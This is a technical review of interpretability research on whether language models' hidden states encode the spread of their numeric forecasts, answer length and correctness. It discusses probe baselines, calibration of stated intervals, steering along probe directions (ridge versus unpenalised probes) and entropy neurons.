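A model with random weights can be a strong baseline for a probe. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to sort series into categories, such as types of human activity. When the input was digits alone, a model with random weights had an average F1 score of 0.572, where 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.547, Mistral 0.579 and Qwen 0.633, so training added little or nothing for two of the three. Always guessing the most common category scored 0.195, so a probe can evidently do much better than that using features that no training has shaped. However, the study used a single random model, and classifying a series differs from predicting the spread of a forecast.

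The most direct control trains the same kind of network on the raw series of numbers. The conclusion can depend on how strong this baseline is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model's eventual answer will be correct, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hidden states scored 0.758, simple surface features 0.515, and a classifier based on word frequencies 0.641. The paper concludes that hidden states don't beat every predictor based on the visible text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), eleven features of the text gave scores of 0.77 and 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the hidden-state probe.

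*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a fairer form of this comparison. Two probes receive the baseline, here the series or a summary of it. One also receives the hidden state and the other a vector of zeros, so any difference in accuracy comes from information in the hidden state that the probe couldn't extract from the baseline. If the two were equally accurate, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the model has a summary of the spread. The model could still have one, since the spread is a function of the series.

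One test is to train the probe on another model's hidden states. If Mistral's hidden states predict Llama's IQR as well as Llama's own do, the probe is probably using properties of the series that any model would represent. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) ran this test for answer correctness, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage on the full test sets. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found something similar by fine-tuning larger models. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly.

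Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage for a model's own states, since two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. They tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in maths. The equivalent for number series would be to train on all series and test only on those where Llama and Mistral have clearly different IQRs. Forecasting may be more like maths, because the relevant information is in the prompt and not in a model's memory.

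Researchers could also test the probe on pairs of series that have the same length and noise level but produce different IQRs in the model's samples. A probe that only estimates noise would rank these pairs correctly half the time. To rule out subtler cues, researchers could choose pairs for which the best raw-series probe predicts equal IQRs. Because each sampled IQR is a noisy estimate, the two would have to differ by about half or more, and a fresh set of samples should confirm the difference.

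A prompt could describe the same numbers as readings from a precise thermometer or from a faulty sensor. If the description changes the spread of the model's samples, a probe that tracks the model's uncertainty should change its prediction by a similar amount. A probe on the raw series would make the same prediction under both descriptions, because its input is the same. The test descriptions would have to differ from those used in training, or the probe could learn to associate "faulty" with a wide distribution. If the probe failed this test, the result would be hard to interpret, because the added text may shift the hidden states in ways that make the probe less accurate.

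The probabilities for a number's first token can reveal part of the spread in the model's prediction, as when the first digit of a two-digit number is uncertain. A linear probe on hidden states should therefore be compared with a baseline that receives only the next-token probabilities, in the same form and with the same kind of probe. Results from other tasks are mixed. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of shortcuts in physics problems, compares a hidden-state probe with a baseline fitted to entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. The probe scored 0.760 and the baseline 0.727, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), hidden states predicted problem difficulty much better than entropy alone did.

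In Piskorz and colleagues' narrowest range, the first token reveals little beyond the sign, so a linear probe that recovered the IQR would have to use other information in the hidden state.

### The effect of sampling settings

The quantity the probe learns to predict also depends on the sampling settings, which are a temperature of 1 and a top-p cutoff of 0.95 at every step. If each of the seven steps needed to write a number such as 0.4732 removes almost 5% of the remaining probability, the samples leave out up to 30% of the original distribution. Much of this loss affects late digits, which barely change the value, but a cut at an early digit can remove part of a tail. If the model puts 96% of its probability between 0.4 and 0.5 and the rest between 0.5 and 0.6, none of the samples will be above 0.5.

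Removing exactly the outer 5% of a normal distribution would make its 95% interval about 15% narrower and its IQR about 6% narrower. Top-p cuts less evenly. If nine first digits are equally likely, it keeps all of them, because any eight total only 89% probability. How much it removes therefore depends on where the distribution lies relative to the boundaries between digits. The probe's intervals describe the sampled distribution, not the full one.

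Temperature changes the spread as well. A temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 60% and 40% into 69% and 31%. The sampling program applies both settings after the model has computed its probabilities, so the hidden state at the comma stays the same while the sampled IQR changes. A probe trained at temperature 1 would generally predict intervals that are too wide for samples at 0.5. The model also can't have stored the exact target, because the target depends on settings the model never receives. At best, the model stores the spread of its unmodified distribution, and the probe learns to convert that into the sampled IQR.

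### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

The five models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and public weights. The results may not carry over to much larger models, which could compute more about a number before writing it or represent the spread of its possible values differently. The task was always to predict the next value of a single series, without accompanying text. Piskorz and colleagues leave forecasts several steps ahead and other kinds of structured data to future work.

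Time series are also awkward for studying a model's own uncertainty, because much of that uncertainty comes from noise visible in the prompt. A question about the length of a river contains no noisy values, so a probe could not predict the spread of the model's answers by measuring scatter in the input, though it could still use cues about how obscure the river is.

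## What models encode about their confidence and the length of their answers

Researchers have also trained probes to predict other properties of a model's upcoming answer, such as its length and whether it will be correct. The prompts in these studies are mostly maths problems and other questions in words, not noisy series of numbers.

### The length of an answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks (probes) to predict the number of tokens in an answer from hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the answer. For models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. Accuracy levelled off at about 16 hidden units, far fewer than the 512 in the probes of Piskorz and colleagues. When the researchers asked the models to estimate their own answer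 lengths, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions, and those of models without instruction tuning were almost unrelated to the true lengths. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of measured lengths. The study used greedy decoding, so each prompt had a single answer length and there was no spread to predict.

*How Much is Left?* used sampled answers and linear probes, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. One probe predicts the total length from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Another predicts how many tokens remain at each position in the answer. The simplest baseline always guesses the dataset's median. A second baseline, the countdown, starts from the first probe's prediction and subtracts one for every token written. These are the average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B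 on school maths problems:

| Target | Constant median | Prompt length and word frequencies | Countdown | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length, at the end of the prompt | 58.7 | 50.5 | – | 42.3 |
| Remaining tokens, during the answer | 70.2 | – | 44.0 | 36.6 |

The probe for total length predicted better than a baseline that always guesses the median, for every model and dataset tested. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was between 57% and 88% of the baseline's. But on the maths problems, a regression on the prompt's length and word frequencies achieved half of the probe's improvement over the baseline, and a stronger text-based predictor might achieve more.

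The researchers also measured how much of the error is unavoidable. They sampled ten answers to each maths problem and found that an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. No prediction made before the answer begins can have a much smaller error. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens therefore closes 69% of the gap between always predicting the median length and this limit. A probe might get slightly more from the hidden state if it were trained to predict the median, which minimises the absolute error used for scoring. This one was trained on squared error, which the mean minimises.

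During the answer, the second probe was more accurate than the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and less accurate by more than one token in 5. Hidden states in the middle of an answer therefore usually contain information that the first estimate lacked. Control probes trained on shuffled targets had errors of 66.5 and 67.6, against 34.5 for the real probe in the same run.

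In Qwen3-4B, a probe's prediction of the number of remaining tokens rose by 73 on average at the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. This doesn't establish that the model was revising its estimate. Long passages tend to follow "Wait" in the training data, so the probe may simply have learned to predict more tokens at that word.

The tests across datasets are more relevant to number series. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat a constant prediction of another dataset's median in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on two synthetic tasks, in which the model counts up or down to a number, did so in only 2 of 28 tests, both on another counting task. In these tasks the number in the prompt determines the answer's length, so a probe can succeed by using that number. A probe trained on synthetic number series could likewise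 learn features that predict the spread only for those series. This may partly explain why the quantile probe of Piskorz and colleagues had low coverage on real data after training on synthetic data.

### The spread of possible lengths

Both probes in *How Much is Left?* predict a typical length, not how much the length varies. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying numeric spread. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In six prompts chosen as examples, the longest answer was two to four times the median length. They trained a network with 512 hidden units to predict a histogram of lengths from the last layer's state at the end of the prompt. For comparison, they trained the same network on only the median of the 16 lengths.

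The network trained on histograms predicted the median length with an average error of 56.8 tokens for Qwen across four kinds of task, compared with 60.7 for the network trained on medians. For Llama, the errors were 44.3 and 45.8. Always guessing the dataset's median gave errors of 131.8 for Qwen and 94.7 for Llama. Training on histograms could reduce the error even if the hidden state held no information about spread, because 16 lengths contain more information about the centre than a single median does.

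The main comparison scores only the predicted median, so it doesn't show whether the histograms had the right width. In all eight combinations of model and task, the typical deviation from the median was between 11.5% and 18.2% of the median length, so a rule that always predicts a deviation of 15% would be roughly right. A probe for spread would have to beat this baseline on prompts with similar median lengths, just as a probe for the IQR has to do more than predict a fixed percentage of the median.

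Another difficulty is that *How Much is Left?* excluded every answer that had not ended after 1,024 tokens. This removed less than 1% of answers on the school maths problems but 31% to 37.5% on a dataset of long reasoning problems. The exclusion has a limited effect on estimates of the typical length of answers that finish, but measuring the spread of lengths requires including the longest answers.

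### Success before the first token

Other probes predict whether an answer will be correct. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They used two targets: whether the most common of several sampled answers is correct, and the success rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The success rate is a property of the model's answer distribution.

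A model's success rate is a poor measure of how widely its numeric answers vary. If the correct answer is 50, a model that answers 50 or 51 with equal probability has a success rate of 50%, and so does one that answers 50 or 500 with equal probability.

The baselines were the number of words in the question and a linear model based on word frequencies. The linear probe usually beat both at predicting whether answers to maths problems were correct. But for single greedy answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe. On coding problems, the word-frequency model beat the probe for a distilled DeepSeek model, by 0.83 to 0.81.

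The researchers also ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. The model writes more reasoning at higher levels, but the probes still use only its states from before it starts writing.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Predicting correctness, linear probe (AUROC) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
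| Predicting correctness, nonlinear probe (AUROC) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Predicting correctness, word frequencies (AUROC) | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Predicting success rate, linear probe (rank correlation) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Predicting success rate, nonlinear probe (rank correlation) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

At the highest level, the nonlinear probe scored 0.76 and the linear one 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still in the hidden state but in a form that a linear probe can't decode. This is doubtful, because the nonlinear probe did slightly worse than the linear one at the medium level and almost completely failed to predict the success rate at the highest level.

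The gap of 0.12 may also be partly due to chance. The AUROC is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. At the highest level the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC for that set depends on how the probe ranks two failures against 28 successes, which is only 56 comparisons. If the three sets count equally, a change in about 20 of those comparisons would produce the whole gap.

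Sampling noise, rather than anything in the hidden state, may explain the falling correlation for the success rate. The researchers sampled only five answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50 from the smaller Qwen models. A success rate estimated from five answers has a standard error of up to 0.22. As the model improves, most success rates approach 100%, and the remaining differences between questions are increasingly due to noise. A probe for numeric spread would face the same problem if most spreads were small and estimated from few samples.

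One of the datasets also contains difficulty ratings based on students' results in the same maths competition. Linear probes predicted these ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, much better than they predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64). The probes' predictions identified the model's failures better than the true human ratings did, so the probes did not rely on human difficulty alone. A similar test for number series could use input noise in place of human difficulty and check whether the probe predicts the model's spread better than the known noise level does.

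Difficulty may also explain some of the results on length. GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer answers to problems that people find harder, so a probe that detects difficulty could partly predict how long an answer will be.

### Internal and stated confidence in a forecaster

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If half of a model's answers have a confidence of 90% and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 40% and are right 40% of the time, the ECE is 0.10.

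Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared stated confidence with probes in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model fine-tuned for forecasting. The questions concern real events, such as where a court hearing will take place, and the answers are a few words of text. The main probe reads hidden states from the model's written reasoning and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The researchers also tested probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air:

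| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Eternis-Forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. The probe's estimates were much closer to the actual accuracy. But a low ECE, like good average coverage, is weak evidence of an internal signal. The model was right on about 37% of questions, so forecasting 37% for every question would give an ECE close to zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

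AUROC measures how well a method makes that distinction, and for Eternis-Forecaster the probe did no better than the stated confidence. The probe's only advantage was the scale of its estimates, which it learned from thousands of real outcomes. Rescaling the stated confidence on the same outcomes might have worked just as well. The researchers did rescale it in a separate experiment on maths problems. For a model they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143), but the probe was better at separating right from wrong answers.

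The evidence for extra information in the hidden states is stronger for the GLM models, where the probes also had a higher AUROC. In cases where the written reasoning had not already revealed the answer or a probability, the probe's advantage was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval included zero.

Some of the probes' accuracy could come from detecting whether the prompt contains the answer. Eternis-Forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% otherwise. If a tenth of the prompts contain the answer, a predictor that detects only this would have an AUROC of about 0.62. The probes did better, so this clue would not fully explain their accuracy.

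The researchers also changed the prompts by removing a news article or inserting a misleading one. Across 1,792 changes, shifts in a probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the stated probability, and both moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In 107 cases where removing an article changed the stated probability but not the written reasoning, the two still moved in the same direction 79% of the time. This resembles the test with a precise and a faulty sensor, but here the probe followed the model's stated probability, not the spread of its answers.

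Another experiment separated the model's stated confidence from the agreement among its samples. As the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of samples that matched the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Over most of that range, stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%. The steady confidence is unsurprising, since the model never receives the temperature as input.

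### The spread of early answers

Sarfati and colleagues also measured how much of a forecast exists before the model writes any reasoning. They gave a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, an empty reasoning block and made it answer immediately. This answer matched the model's most common answer after full reasoning on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of newer questions. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Full reasoning raised accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points.

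The immediate answer also has a distribution. The researchers took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities pᵢ to sum to one, and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

The entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability and about 2.1 if all eight are equally likely. The researchers divided the 302 test questions into thirds by entropy. After full reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the lowest third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. The spread of the early answers is therefore strongly related to accuracy.

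A small classifier used the entropy and three related measures, such as the gap between the two most probable answers, to decide when the model should skip its reasoning. This saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens and changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Reasoning helped by about four points in both the middle and the highest third of questions, so the results don't support the researchers' suggestion that it helps mainly in the middle third. Each third also has only about 100 questions.

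This spread, measured as entropy, comes from the model's output probabilities, so the experiment needed no probe. Entropy also differs from the spread of a number because it ignores how far apart the answers are. A model that answers 49 or 50 with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does one that answers 40 or 59 with equal probability. A hidden state could therefore encode the entropy of a numeric answer accurately without encoding its interquartile range.

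### Intervals stated in words

Stated intervals do express numeric spread, and one can compare them with the true answers. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, with 95% intervals. The forecasting benchmark *QuantSightBench* asked 1,000 questions about future quantities and let the models search news articles. In both studies, as in the earlier one on powers of ten, the intervals contained the true answer far less often than they should:

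| Study | Task | Stated level | Intervals that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QuantSightBench* | Forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and reasoning effort |
| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten | 99% | about 65% on average |

The same problem occurs when models can analyse data. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, every model's 95% intervals for the size of a causal effect contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both exams. One exam had only seven such tasks per run, so its figures for individual models are imprecise.

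Larger models tend to do better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the population statistics, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning has mixed effects. Hobor and colleagues found that it made intervals wider without improving coverage overall. In *QuantSightBench*, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not help GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4's coverage there fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt asked for an interval without specifying 90%.

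In *QuantSightBench*, models stated wider intervals when their estimates were further from the truth, though not wide enough to reach 90% coverage. The analysis divides both the width and the error by the true answer, and this shared divisor can create part of the relationship, as it can with the IQR divided by the median. Models did worst on large quantities, with most covering more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000.

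Conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts intervals using questions with known answers, can correct the average coverage. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the stated interval and found the value that about 95% of these ratios stay below. If that value is 2, each new interval extends two stated widths on either side of the estimate, which makes it four times as wide. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The correction guarantees only average coverage, so it doesn't show that the model gave wider intervals to the questions where its errors were larger.

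The spread of a model's token probabilities, the interval it states and its actual error may not match. For GPT-4o-mini, the intervals that Epstein and colleagues built from token probabilities had better coverage than the stated ones. But at the 90% level they did worse on a score that penalises both width and missed answers (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better), because their extra width outweighed the gain in coverage.

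The time-series results of Piskorz and colleagues show a similar gap between the spread of a model's distribution and the size of its errors. In the range from −1 to 1, the model's distribution has an estimated standard deviation of 0.14, and its typical forecast error is 0.24. If the distribution and the errors are both roughly normal, a 90% interval extends 0.23 on either side of the forecast and contains only about two thirds of the true values. Intervals from a probe that recovered the model's distribution perfectly would have the same coverage.

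## Whether changing the encoded quantity changes the output

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about the spread of a model's answers, but the model may not use that information when it writes its digits. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected. Suppose a linear probe reads a median of 12.3 from the state at the last comma. A researcher can shift the state along the probe's direction until the probe reads 14.3, then sample the model's answers from there. If the median of those answers rises by about 2, the direction affects the output as the probe implies. Even an accurate probe can find a direction that has no effect on the output, in which case the median would stay at 12.3.

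Researchers can also erase a direction and measure how performance changes. When Huang and Wang removed the volatility signal from a small transformer, its forecasts got worse. A drop in performance is harder to interpret than a predicted shift in the output. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, erasing a direction linked to one type of failure lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing it did more harm than erasing any of ten random directions. The paper offers two explanations that fit equally well. The model may depend on this direction, or the direction may only overlap with others that the model depends on.

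### Why an accurate probe can have an inert direction

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that how researchers fit a linear probe can determine whether its direction has any effect on the model's output. An ordinary least-squares probe minimises the squared error on its training data. A ridge probe minimises that error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights.

To see the difference, one can describe the hidden states by their principal components, a set of uncorrelated directions. The fitting problem then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If z is a state's position along one direction and f is the target, both measured from their averages, the best weight w minimises

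Σ(w·z − f)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone, so a direction with very little variance can get a large weight even when its covariance is negligible.

For example, suppose that the target has a variance of 1 and that there are 8,000 examples. Along direction A, which the model uses, the states have a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1. Direction B is unrelated to the target, and the states have a variance of only 0.0001 along it. The standard deviation along B is therefore 0.01, so the sample covariance with the target will typically be about 0.01/√8,000, or 0.00011, rather than exactly zero.

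| | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

B dominates the unpenalised probe's direction but hardly affects its predictions, because the states barely vary along B. An edit along the probe's direction therefore moves the state mostly along B. It moves the state along A only about 5% as far as an edit along A alone would for the same change in the probe's reading. A real hidden state may have thousands of directions like B, which would reduce the movement along A further. If an edit along a probe's direction doesn't change the output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores the quantity. The model may use a direction that makes up a small part of the probe's direction, with the rest mostly noise.

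### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested this with prompts about 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. The probes read the birth year from the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of the name.

The researchers take two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They replace the component of the first person's state along the probe's direction with the same component from the second person's state. They then compute the expected decade, which is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. If the model uses the direction, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. The intervention error is the squared difference between the expected decade and the second person's true decade.

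For comparison, they also trained a direction to minimise the intervention error itself, using Distributed Alignment Search. In the table, always guessing the average year would give a decoding error of 1.

| Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to the direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
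| Penalised probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe decodes best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction leaves the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. In this case, an ordinary test on new people would have revealed the problem. With a fifth of the data held out, the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's stayed at about 0.28.

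The unpenalised probe spreads its weight over many components, which might change the output together even if none does so alone. The researchers therefore searched combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights for a direction that changes the output, and found none. The penalised probe gives little weight to the component with the largest variance (25,570), so it doesn't simply follow the directions that vary most.

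Halving the error is weaker evidence than it seems, because an edit that pushed every prediction to the average decade would also reduce the error to about 7 if the model's predictions vary about as much as the true decades do. Making the model unsure of the digit would have roughly the same effect, since the average of ten equally likely digits is 4.5. The angles in the table make these explanations less likely. The researchers fitted the penalised probe only to read birth years, yet its direction is within 26° of the one trained on interventions, while two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart. A more direct test would pair the same first person with several second people and check whether the predicted decade changes to match each second person's.

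### Belief states

The other experiment uses the small transformer whose hidden states Shai and colleagues had mapped onto a fractal of belief states. The correct next-token distribution is known exactly for every belief state. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on every possible sequence of one to eight tokens, so there was no sampling noise.

The unpenalised probe reproduced the fractal almost perfectly, with a decoding error of 0.00009, while the penalised probe's picture was visibly distorted, with an error of 0.0040. But the intervention error was 0.214 for the unpenalised probe, compared with 0.0020 for the penalised probe and 0.0019 for the directions trained on interventions. Testing decoding on held-out data would not have revealed this problem, because the unpenalised probe still decoded about ten times as accurately as the penalised one on sequences left out of the fitting,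 even though intervening with it still had no effect on the output.

A single direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues do not establish why this direction carries any information about the target. It may be a numerical artefact, because the probe reads the state just after a normalisation step that fixes a weighted sum of its entries, which should leave only rounding error in one direction. If it is an artefact, probes on middle layers would be less prone to such an extreme failure.

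The penalised probe's success shows that editing this transformer's belief states can steer its output. But in this process, different belief states generally give different next-token distributions, and the edited state feeds directly into the output layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model uses distinctions that matter only for later tokens, which a summary of a multi-digit number would require.

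Emneby and colleagues point out that they tested only one language model and that even the best directions give only partial control. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes are classifiers. It explains why unpenalised probes go wrong but doesn't guarantee that a penalised probe finds what the model uses. Strengthening the penalty first reduced intervention error, then increased it, so they recommend choosing the penalty by intervention instead of by decoding accuracy.

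### Earlier steering of numeric attributes

Birth years were a good test case because Heinzerling and Inui (2024) had already changed a model's answers about them in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama 2 13B for numeric facts about people and places, and looked for directions in its hidden states that varied with its answers. They used partial least squares, which selects directions by their covariance with those answers and so largely avoids directions that barely vary.

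The unedited model answered 1902 when asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. As the researchers pushed the hidden states further along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the other way gave 1882 and 1880. Answers about populations changed less smoothly. The answer for the town of Zittau jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step, and later to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. The last two figures probably appeared because they are common in text as the populations of China and the world.

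The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the answer averaged 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevations, 0.65 for populations and 0.55 for longitudes. Decoding accuracy predicted these results poorly. Elevation was the hardest property to decode, with an R² of 0.43 against at least 0.79 for the other five, yet it was among the easiest to steer. Longitude was easy to decode but hard to steer. Its jump from 180° to −180° may lower the correlation.

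The edits also affected properties they were not meant to change. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the correlation averaged 0.65 for the target property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions may encode small and large numbers in general. This would be a problem for an experiment on spread. Larger numbers usually have larger interquartile ranges, so an edit that made every answer larger could widen the distribution without changing any representation of uncertainty.

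The measure also gives a high score to any edit that changes the answers in the right order, even if the size of the change is wrong. Each edited prompt yielded one number, so the experiment shows how the edits affected the value of the answer but not the spread around it.

### What follows for probes of spread

Nobody has shown that a language model uses the information that a probe for numeric spread decodes. The result from Emneby and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to the quantile probe of Piskorz and colleagues, because that probe has a hidden layer and therefore no single direction along which to shift the state. It also uses strong weight decay, which, like the ridge penalty, discourages large weights on directions that barely vary.

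Weight decay doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In the birth-year experiment, the researchers had to run interventions to find out which weight decay penalty worked best. For a nonlinear probe, they could calculate which small change to the hidden state would most increase the predicted IQR, then make that change. But neural networks are often sensitive to tiny, meaningless changes, so the edit might alter the probe's prediction without changing the model's answers.

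The warning applies more directly to linear probes for spread, which would otherwise be easier to interpret. The study's joined hidden states have 32,768 entries, and its narrowest range has about 14,400 training series. An unpenalised linear probe would therefore have more weights than examples and could fit every training series exactly, in infinitely many ways.

### Entropy neurons

Some parts of a language model do control its confidence, and researchers found them without a probe for uncertainty. A neuron in the last feed-forward step adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The model then normalises the state, which means that it rescales the state to a standard size. The output layer turns the result into a score for every token. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons with large weights that seemed to have almost no direct effect on these scores.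 Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these "entropy neurons" affect the output:

1. The neuron adds a large vector along directions that the output layer nearly ignores. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are of this kind.
2. The hidden state becomes longer, so normalisation shrinks its other components.
3. The scores of all tokens move closer together, which makes the probabilities more even.

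Suppose the digit "1" has a score of 2, "2" has a score of 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The two digits then have probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron causes normalisation to halve the scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The model is less confident, but "1" is still the most probable digit.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of single neurons with their averages, with and without holding the normalisation factor fixed. Holding it fixed removed a substantial part of the effect of the replacement for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama-2-7B, the main model Piskorz and colleagues studied.

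Entropy neurons seem to reduce the risk of confident mistakes. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, GPT-2 Small became very confident during the second copy. Keeping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence.

Later work supports the role of normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced every normalisation step in GPT-2 with a fixed scaling and fine-tuned the models. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages then had no effect on the loss. The model also became overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the function of these neurons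 explains only part of this fall.

Entropy neurons may affect a model's answer as well as its confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines cases where the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. Disabling entropy neurons switched the model's answer between the prompt's version and the learned one more often than disabling random sets of neurons did. In a forecast, disabling them might switch the model between continuing the series and writing a number that is common in text.

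### Flattening a digit and widening a number

An entropy neuron flattens the next-token distribution. If each token is one digit, this is different from widening the distribution over whole numbers.

For the series near 12, nearly all the probability at the comma is on "1". Flattening that distribution moves some probability to other first digits, which lead to answers such as 3 or 25. This makes the tails much longer but may barely change the median and IQR. Doubling the IQR from 0.3 to 0.6 requires keeping the first digit at "1" and changing the probabilities of the later digits.

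Flattening can also shift the mean. If the two first digits in the earlier example begin two-digit numbers with evenly distributed second digits, changing their probabilities from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27% widens the distribution but also raises the mean forecast from 15.7 to 17.2.

A distribution can also become wider without any digit becoming less certain. Changing model A, which answers 49 or 50, into model B, which answers 40 or 59, multiplies the standard deviation by nineteen but leaves each digit's entropy unchanged.

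An entropy neuron in the last layer affects the prediction of only one token at a time, because later positions have no access to that layer's output from earlier positions. To widen the distribution over an entire multi-digit number, the model would have to store the width in a lower layer or recompute it at each digit.

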